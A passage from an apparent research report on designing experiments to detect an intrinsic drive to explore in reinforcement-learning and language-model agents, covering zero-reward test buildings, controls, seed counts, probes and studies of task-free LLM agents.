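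Running the test with and without each misleading object controls for its effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used an invisible object as a baseline. Their maze agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to something else, so the agent would have to step on a visible object more often than that for the object to count as attractive.

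An agent that has just finished several rewarded episodes may keep searching because it remembers the rewards. Clearing its memory solves this, but in some tests the agent must already know certain things. In those tests, the experimenter can script the agent's first actions so that every agent begins with the same evidence. Training must also include scripted steps, or they will be another unfamiliar input.

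Finally, moving has to carry a penalty, since otherwise a reward seeker that has given up has no reason to stand still. The agent also needs something else to do, as people do in the free-choice measure, so it should be able to wait without a penalty. The total reward can then be slightly negative, but the experimenter fixes the reward for the goal at zero.

### A building for the test

The following protocol combines these controls. Its numbers are suggestions that make the predictions easy to calculate.

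The agent starts in a hall with eight rooms. Six have blue doors and may contain a goal, and two have red doors and never do. The rooms look different in every building. Each door displays a price for entering, which varies in training but is normally 0.04 for a blue door. The agent has five episodes of 50 steps in each building, keeps its memory between them, and receives its last reward as an input. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the goal in each episode. All episodes run to their full length, so that the end of an episode gives no information about reward. Training uses thousands of buildings:

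- 60% have a goal behind a random blue door. In half of them a green block marks the goal, and in the other half only the reward does.
- 20% have no goal, and nothing tells the agent this.
- 20% have no goal, and a lit lamp in the hall signals it.

If doors in lit buildings had a price during training, the agent would learn to stay in the hall, and training might remove the drive that the experimenter wants to detect. Doors in lit buildings should therefore be free during training, as should red doors everywhere, so that reward gives the agent little reason to enter these rooms or avoid them. The experimenter adds the prices only in the test. Because the agent will have seen lamps and prices separately but never together, it may fail to combine them. Varying the price partly checks for this, since an agent that takes the price into account should enter fewer rooms as it rises.

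In an unlit building, a reward seeker should enter all six blue rooms. The building contains a goal with probability 0.75, so the first room has it with probability 0.125. If the first five rooms are empty, the sixth has it with probability 1/3. These probabilities are high enough to justify the 0.04 penalty for entering each room. After finding all six rooms empty, the reward seeker should wait in the hall. In a lit building, it should wait there from the start.

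The experimenter runs five agents:

| Agent | Purpose | Expected in a lit building with prices |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Shows coverage without memory or aim | Enters rooms by chance |
| Untrained network | Shows movement that comes from the architecture | Hard to predict |
| Greedy program that knows the true probabilities | Shows how much searching reward can justify | Waits |
| Reward-trained network | The agent under test | Waits, if it explores only for reward |
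| Bonus-trained network | Positive control | Enters each room once |

The bonus-trained agent gets an extra 0.06 for every room or picture that is new to it in the current building, which is more than the penalty for entering a room. But training with a bonus doesn't guarantee a curious agent. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a bonus to train a simulated running robot that had to discover which of two directions was rewarded. Without the bonus, even an agent with access to the correct beliefs about the task failed to learn. With it, the agent learned to run far enough in one direction to check for reward and turn around if there was none, which is close to the best strategy for earning reward. The experimenter should therefore confirm that the positive control accepts the penalty for entering red rooms in ordinary buildings before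 relying on it.

The main test varies the goal's reward and the green block independently.

| | Green block present | Green block absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal pays 1** | Shows whether the agent can do the task | Shows whether the agent recognises the goal by its reward |
| **Goal pays 0** | An agent that settles at the block was probably seeking the block | A reward seeker enters the six blue rooms, then waits |

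Until the agent first reaches the goal, its experience is the same whether the goal gives a reward of 1 or 0. Any difference in behaviour before then must be due to chance or leaked information, so comparing behaviour over this period checks the experiment with no extra work. The experimenter then repeats the no-reward, no-block condition with the lamp lit.

The rewarded conditions also guard against mistaking an agent that can't explore for one that isn't inclined to. An agent that can't find its way out of a room will explore little, however curious it is. Similarly, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats goal-directedness as the willingness to use a capability, and estimates each model's capabilities from subtasks.

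### One choice left

Robert Wilson and colleagues developed the Horizon Task to separate two ways people explore (*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, 2014). *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes how the task works.

1. A player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown.
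2. The game dictates the first four choices. The player sees either two payouts from each machine, or one from one machine and three from the other.
3. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows which.

After an unequal start, choosing the less familiar machine counts as directed exploration. After an equal start, choosing the machine with the lower average counts as random exploration. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because after that players see more of the machine they think pays better, which makes it hard to separate information from reward.

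People explore more in both ways when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. Agents trained only on reward do the same, so the fact that an agent explores more when it has more time doesn't show that it is curious. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, gave the task to meta-RL agents whose networks had a limited description length (the number of bits needed to store them). A longer horizon increased both kinds of exploration, and it increased directed exploration more in agents with more bits.

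The one-choice games are more useful for detecting curiosity, because instrumental exploration should disappear on the last choice. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses these games as a baseline to control for how much people like or dislike ambiguity. A zero-reward study aims to measure this preference.

These games should be run with successes as well as zeros, because a greedy agent can prefer the less-tried machine when every reward is zero. Suppose the dictated choices give one failure on machine A and three on machine B. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rates are 1/3 for A and 1/5 for B, so a greedy agent picks A. If every dictated choice succeeds instead, the estimates are 2/3 and 4/5, and the greedy agent picks B. An agent that picks A in both cases, with one choice left, gives up about 0.13 in expected reward in the second. That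 would be evidence that it values the information, provided that it doesn't also pick A when the machines have been tried equally often and A has succeeded less often.

Zajkowski and colleagues had a related problem when they modelled people's choices. An optimistic starting estimate made the less familiar machine attractive, much as a bonus for information would, so the two effects were hard to separate in the model. They suggest dictating more choices, which would reduce the influence of the starting estimate. For an agent, the experimenter can use both remedies. Two blue rooms that give reward at random can replace the machines, and a counter in the hall can show how many choices remain.

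### A price on useless information

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) sold people information they couldn't use. In each round, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for the result, five cards turned over one by one, either from a set in which a majority of black cards meant a win or from a set in which the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, payable only after a win. Someone who cared only about money would be indifferent between the sets when the informative one was free and would never pay for it.

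The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up about 2.9% of their available winnings. They chose these cards less often as the price rose, but their interest didn't fade significantly over the session. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* cites later studies in which people exerted physical effort or endured pain for similar information.

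Bennett and colleagues tested whether people paid for information more often than never. That test would be too easy for a network, because occasional slips would be enough to pass it. Their comparison of models is stronger evidence. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they only maximise reward.

With an agent, the experimenter can measure slips directly by selling three notices in the hall.

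- The **map** shows which blue room contains the goal.
- The **picture** is one of six images and has no connection with the goal.
- The **blank** is an empty sheet.

To set the prices, we need to know what the map is worth to a reward seeker. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates the value of information about a reward by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one:

value of information = Σ P(M) · [V_M(informed) − V_M(ignorant)]

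Here M is a possible environment, P(M) is its probability, and V_M is the agent's expected return in it. Suppose the building is certain to contain a goal. An agent without the map enters 3.5 blue rooms on average to find it, and an agent with the map enters one. With a penalty of 0.04 per room, the map raises the expected return by 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. It helps only in the first episode, because the agent remembers where the goal is afterwards.

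A reward seeker should therefore buy the map for 0.08 but not for 0.12, and shouldn't pay anything for the picture or the blank. The bonus-trained agent should pay up to 0.06 for a new picture. An agent that buys the blank as often as the picture buys notices out of habit. During training, the map has a price but the other notices are free, for the same reason as the red doors.

The map and the picture each have six equally likely versions, so both provide log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the picture contained less information, an agent could ignore it for that reason. Equal information doesn't mean equal importance, though. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) quotes a 1966 example in which losing all your money on the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, so learning of either gives you the same amount of information.

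### A new room with nothing in it

The last test offers a choice between a familiar room and a new one, when neither can contain a goal. Choosing something new isn't enough to show intrinsic exploration, because people can have instrumental reasons for doing so. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that people more often chose options they knew less about when they had more choices left to make.

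In a lit building, the scripted start takes the agent into one red room ten times. The agent then has to choose between that room and a second red room it hasn't visited, where the penalty for entering is 0.01 larger. A reward seeker should choose the familiar room, a random agent should choose each about half the time, and a curious agent should choose the new one. If the scripted visits continue until both rooms are familiar, the curious agent's preference should fade.

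An agent that tends to alternate between left and right, as the labyrinth mice did, would also choose the new room after ten visits to the other room. The scripted start should therefore end with a trip elsewhere, and the new room should be on the left in half of the runs.

### What each result would mean

The experimenter should choose the main measure before running the test. A natural choice is the number of rooms the agent pays to enter in lit buildings. The table lists the conclusion to draw from each of the most likely patterns of results.

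| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Zeros and the lamp make no difference to the reward-trained agent | It may not register them, so the test can't reveal its motive |
| It enters rooms about as often, and in as little order, as the random walk or untrained network | Noise or architecture can explain its exploration |
| It searches the blue rooms once, waits in lit buildings, and buys only the map | Instrumental exploration |
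| It enters rooms in lit buildings at any price, treats new and familiar rooms alike, and buys blanks as often as pictures | Habit |
| It pays for new rooms and pictures up to a limit, doesn't buy blanks, and still prefers the less familiar option with one choice left | An intrinsic drive to explore, in the strictest sense |
| It pays for new rooms but not for pictures | An attraction to new places, but not to information in general |
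| The bonus-trained agent behaves like the reward-trained one | The test isn't sensitive enough for a negative result to count |

Several tests would need to agree to support an intrinsic drive, because each result has an alternative explanation. For example, an agent may overestimate the chance of a goal behind a red door, but that wouldn't explain why it buys pictures.

### How many agents and how many buildings?

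To support a claim about one trained network, it is enough to test that network in enough buildings. With 400 buildings, the standard error of any proportion is at most 2.5 percentage points. A claim about the training method requires many networks, because 400 runs of one network don't show how much results vary between networks trained the same way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem, although most still navigated well. In a separate batch of 512, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If curiosity depends on the seed in the same way, an experimenter who trains only one agent may get an atypical one.

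*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that researchers commonly use three to ten runs per task. So few runs can easily mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran the same algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds based on the size of the difference one wants to detect. For a t-test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a standard calculation gives 17 seeds per group if the difference is one standard deviation and 64 if it is half a standard deviation.

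Thirty seeds for each kind of trained agent would be a reasonable minimum, because the positive control should differ a lot from an agent that explores only for reward. If all 30 reward-trained agents show the same pattern, we can be 95% confident that at least 90% of agents trained this way would show it. But if one agent in 500 is an exception, a batch of 30 will include no exceptions 94% of the time.

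*Position* (2024) estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per environment, and recommends experiments that give insight into how an algorithm behaves. The zero-reward test is such an experiment, so 30 seeds may be enough. But the 400 buildings all come from the same generator, so a claim about exploration in general would need similar results in at least two quite different environments, such as an open landscape and a bandit.

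### Looking inside the network

When behaviour alone doesn't show why an agent ignored the lamp, the experimenter can try a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal activations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent runs past it. If a good probe can't predict from an agent's activations whether the lamp is lit, the agent's searching in lit buildings is probably not evidence of curiosity. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the agent may still not use it.

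Probes can also recover an agent's map. Arghal and colleagues trained one to identify what was in each square of the grid from the language model's activations. It was right about 70% of the time and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was less accurate for walls. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the map decoded by the probe, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement must be chance, though, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map.

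A decoded map could show whether the room-searching agent remembers which rooms it has entered. An agent that has forgotten its first visit to a room may re-enter it to search for reward. That explanation is much less likely if the probe shows that the agent remembers the room was empty.

Plans are harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues' best probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time and all of its next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. A powerful probe might solve the maze itself instead of reading the model's plan, so they tried probes of three sizes, and the largest wasn't consistently better. But predictable moves needn't come from a plan to learn something, since a habit of opening doors from left to right would also be easy to decode.

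A probe should be tested on data it was not trained on and compared with a simple baseline. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. Their baseline was a prediction based on the agent's average movement. Without such a baseline, a probe can seem to reveal foresight when the agent is just walking steadily in one direction.

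Many reinforcement-learning agents also output an estimate of their future reward, which can be read without a probe. If the estimate is near zero in a lit building and the agent still gives something up to enter rooms, it probably has some reason other than expecting a goal. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the estimate and the choice of action are separate outputs and may rely on different information.

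To find out what drives the searching, the experimenter has to change the agent's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. One could alter the record of a visited room so that it resembles an unvisited one. If the agent goes back, that would show that memory guides the search, but both curious agents and reward seekers use memory. Lowering the agent's internal expectation of reward in an unlit building would be more informative, because a reward seeker should then stop searching, while a curious agent should continue.

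This kind of intervention may be difficult. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to move the agent or the goal on the model's internal map, the agent's choices changed only when they edited all layers at once at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked had no effect. So if an edit fails to stop the search, the agent may be curious, or the experimenter may have edited the wrong part of the network. The experimenter should first show that the same edit works on an agent known to explore only for reward, such as a small network trained to imitate the greedy program.

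## What do language-model agents do when they are given no task?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads a prompt and a record of its earlier actions and their results, then writes its next action as text. An experimenter could look for an intrinsic drive to explore by giving such an agent tools but no task and watching what it does.

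Giving a language-model agent no task resembles the zero-reward test, since both take away the agent's usual reason to act. Developers often use reward to train language models, but most agents built on them are frozen after training and get their goals from the prompt. They receive no numerical reward, so fixing it at zero would change nothing.

An agent in a zero-reward test still has whatever goal it learned in training, and a run of zeros is evidence that it hasn't reached that goal. A language-model agent given no task has no task to fail. We can work out what a pure reward seeker would do in a building full of empty rooms, but not what an agent that only completes tasks would do when it has no task. It might wait, ask for instructions, or guess what the user would like and do that, which could easily look like curiosity.

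An experimenter can't remove a prompt's influence the way they can set reward to zero, because any opening text suggests what kind of situation the agent is in. Even a bare list of tools suggests that the agent should use them.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from 2025 without a task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agent could save notes and message a human operator, who replied but never wrote first. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which became its input for the next.

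Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent invented a project and carried it out. One agent started with ant colonies, designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it looked for bugs by working through the code in text.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, one agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead and recorded that the prediction had failed. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

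| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between models are probably real. If the model made no difference and each run fell into a pattern at the overall rates, three or more of the six models would show the same pattern in every run only about 3% of the time. The boundaries between patterns are fuzzy, though. For example, Szeider counted one Grok run as a project but noted its "philosophical undertones".

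It's less clear that any of this was exploration. The agents had almost nothing to explore, since their notes contained only what they had written, and the material on ants came from the model's training. Only the operator could tell them something new. The agent with the ant project ran on o3, the model that asked for the least information, averaging 0.7 messages to the operator per run compared with 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

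### What the prompt asked for

At the start of each cycle, the agents received a system prompt saying that they had no task and could do what they wanted. But the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". The agent with the ant project repeated the prompt's phrase in the objective it set itself, "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator explained that the study was about what agents investigate when free to choose.

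Szeider describes no way for the agents to stop. The program started a new cycle as soon as the last one ended, so ten cycles of activity aren't evidence of persistence. It also warned agents when their reflections became too similar to earlier ones, although this rarely happened within ten cycles.

Even the agents' philosophizing may come partly from the prompt's wording, since one paragraph begins with "You exist in cycles." But all six models received the same prompt, so it can't explain why they responded so differently. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

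The closest thing to a control is *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), which gave Qwen3-4B tools for listing, reading and writing files and let it choose its own tasks. The agent looked through its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. When left to itself for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. These are informal observations of one small model, but they suggest that a sentence in the prompt can determine whether an agent explores.

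In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed even more of the prompt, giving models minimal inputs that mentioned no topic. The text frequently degenerated into repeated phrases, but its subjects differed between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while DeepSeek's models often wrote about religion. Models therefore tend toward particular subjects unprompted, and some of the differences between Szeider's agents may reflect this. Such a tendency differs from curiosity, because a model can write about programming indefinitely without finding anything out.

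### A neutral prompt and a way to stop

A better version of the experiment would give the agent something to find, such as a folder of forty unfamiliar files, and vary only the opening instruction.

| Opening instruction | What it tests |
|---|---|
| You are designed for continuous exploration. | Whether the original result recurs |
| You are designed for continuous tidying. | Whether the agent does whatever the prompt names |
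| There is no task. You can use the tools or end the session. | Whether it explores without a request |
| There is no task yet. Wait for instructions. | Whether it explores when the prompt suggests waiting |

If the agent opens files under the first instruction, tidies them under the second and ends the session under the third, it was exploring to comply with the prompt. If it opens about as many files under all four, the prompt isn't causing the exploration. Each instruction needs several paraphrases because no single wording is neutral.

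Giving the agent the option to stop would show whether it continues only because the program keeps restarting it. But an agent may stop early for reasons other than a lack of curiosity. Chat models learn to end their turn once they have dealt with a request, so with no request they may end it immediately. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated households, science labs and a crafting game without a task, and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. They scored each agent by how much of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions it discovered. Even with the instruction to explore, agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar places.

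Ye and colleagues then rewarded agents for their checklist score during part of training, and coverage improved substantially. This reward is extrinsic because it comes from a checklist the agents don't have. The agents were also still following an instruction to explore. The result does show that exploring is partly a skill, so experimenters should check that an agent can explore when asked before interpreting its failure to explore unasked.

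An agent that keeps opening files under the neutral instruction may also be preparing for a task it expects later. The experimenter could tell it that no task will follow and that the session's records will be deleted. If the agent believes this, it will expect no later chance to use the information, as with the last choice in a bandit task.

### Withholding feedback instead

Keeping the task but falsifying or removing the feedback is closer to a zero-reward test. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*) falsified or removed the scores in models' contexts (the text a model reads before it answers), and this made little difference. One experiment tested six models on programming problems, for 360 combinations of model and problem. Seeing earlier attempts with true scores helped in 147 combinations, but true scores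 beat both random and reversed scores in only 14.

They also measured how often one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, repeated itself. When it saw no earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of ten it had produced before. Showing it those ten programs without scores raised this to 34.3%. It repeated the worst of the ten 3.1% of the time and the best 1.8%. Adding the true scores changed these figures to 2.5% and 3.0%, so the model responded only slightly to the scores.

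In a zero-reward run, a language-model agent that tends to copy its context might repeat failed actions instead of exploring, and it would become more likely to do so as its context filled with failures. An experimenter could mistake the repetition for a lack of curiosity or a determination to succeed, when it came mostly from copying.

Earlier studies found that reward mattered more. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), models used their own past guesses and the resulting rewards to learn to sort messages into categories, and removing or reversing the rewards eliminated nearly all the improvement. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) included a condition with every reward set to zero and reported worse performance when the reward was absent. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because a past guess among dozens of categories is of little use if the model doesn't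 know whether it was right, while an old program may contain reusable code. All three studies measured how well the models performed, so none of them shows whether a model without feedback explores less.

### Are these agents only sampling?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore by random sampling rather than out of curiosity. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next word. An agent can vary its behaviour by sampling more randomly, generating several answers or retrieving documents, which they call interaction-level exploration, but this changes only the model's input or how the program picks from its output. They argue that curiosity also requires model-level adaptation, in which the agent's predictions about its environment improve because of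 what it observes there.

They list five commitments that a curious agent has to meet:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. **Act to learn.** It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it learned remains available after the observations have left its context.
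5. **Choose what to investigate.** It sets its own questions.

The first four commitments define curiosity about a subject that someone else has chosen, and the fifth applies only to open-ended settings. The Gemini agent that predicted its own next action doesn't meet even the first, because its prediction was about its own output. Szeider's agents chose their own subjects, as the fifth requires, but the prompt had told them to.

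Amayuelas and colleagues concede that learning within the context might meet the first two commitments. The model's predictions can become more accurate as observations accumulate, without any change to its weights. They argue that this doesn't meet the third commitment, because nothing makes the agent choose actions for what it would learn. They also argue that it doesn't meet the fourth, because the improvement disappears along with the text.

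This concession weakens the argument from fixed weights, because the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of levers also had fixed weights and still learned which lever was better. The fourth commitment seems to concern memory more than motive. We would still call someone with severe amnesia curious if they opened a box to see what was inside, even if they forgot the contents within minutes.

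The third commitment is therefore the most important one for an intrinsic drive. We can't determine whether an agent meets it just by knowing that its weights are fixed, because training could have produced a network that prefers informative actions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. This conclusion is more cautious than their main claim and better supported.

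They propose a behavioural test for the third commitment. Among actions that are about equally useful for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. The first half of the test resembles the one-choice games, but the second needs a separate, removable signal, which ordinary language models lack and some systems built around them have. WorldLLM, one of their examples, keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes more, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions. They think it meets the first four commitments, even though its weights don't change.

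*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) is cited as evidence that ordinary agents fall short. In it, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions in agents' working environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On everyday tasks such as managing email, in 97.54% of runs one model read that a certain command would return the full solution, but it called that command in only 0.53%. More reasoning raised this model's rate of following up discovered solutions on the command-line tasks from 18% to 46%.

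This is weak evidence about intrinsic curiosity, because the ignored information was extremely useful. Even an agent with no curiosity should have opened the file to complete its task, so these agents were poor at instrumental exploration. Some may also have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating.

### Agents trained to explore

The best evidence that a language-model agent can do more than sample comes from LaMer, which Jiang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It is the method that trains a model on sequences of three attempts. The credit for a move in attempt n is

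credit = gₙ + γ · gₙ₊₁ + γ² · gₙ₊₂

where gₙ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, the other terms are the returns of any later attempts, and γ is normally 0.6. Success pays 10 and failure pays 0. Suppose the first attempt fails but reveals enough for the second to succeed. If we ignore discounting within attempts, ordinary training gives the first attempt's moves a credit of 0, while LaMer gives them 0.6 × 10 = 6. An informative failure is therefore worth more than half as much as a success.

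The agent's weights are fixed at test time, so any improvement from one attempt to the next has to come from the context or from luck. On Sokoban, the best method trained on single attempts solved 41.6% of puzzles on the first try and 44.1% within three, while LaMer went from 42.4% to 55.9%. Written reflections on earlier attempts account for much of this improvement, since a version without them reached only 34.8%. On two kinds of household task absent from training, LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training.

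These results show that the agent adapts to what it observes, but they don't show an intrinsic drive. The credit for each move consists only of task reward, so training favours gathering information only when success follows. The prompts also state the goal, and each attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches it. After a failed attempt, the agent reads that it didn't complete the task, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward. If an experimenter showed it this message after every attempt, we should expect it to keep changing its approach to try to succeed.

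*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMPO², a method that gives the agent an intrinsic reward of 1/n during training, where n is the number of similar situations it has already encountered. The agent also writes itself tips after each attempt and can consult them in later ones. On simulated science experiments, the agent averaged 75.9 points, compared with 33.2 for a standard method.

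When Liu and colleagues removed the novelty bonus, learning levelled off at a lower score. Halving the bonus, doubling it or replacing it with a different one made little difference to the final score. They ran this comparison on a single task, mixing paints to make a given colour. The bonus probably helped by keeping the agent's behaviour varied enough during training to find the task reward.

EMPO² agents are intrinsically motivated in the sense that their training objective included a bonus. Whether they have a drive to explore after training is unknown, because Liu and colleagues always gave them a task and measured how well they did it. The prompt for the science experiments also told the agent, "You could try to explore different actions", so even exploration during the test could have been a response to the instructions.

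An experimenter could compare the versions trained with and without the bonus by giving each a neutral prompt with no task, the folder of unfamiliar files and the option to stop. If the bonus-trained agents consistently opened more files, the bonus would be the most likely cause, since the rest of their training was the same. The experimenter would still have to attach a penalty to opening files to tell a drive from a habit.
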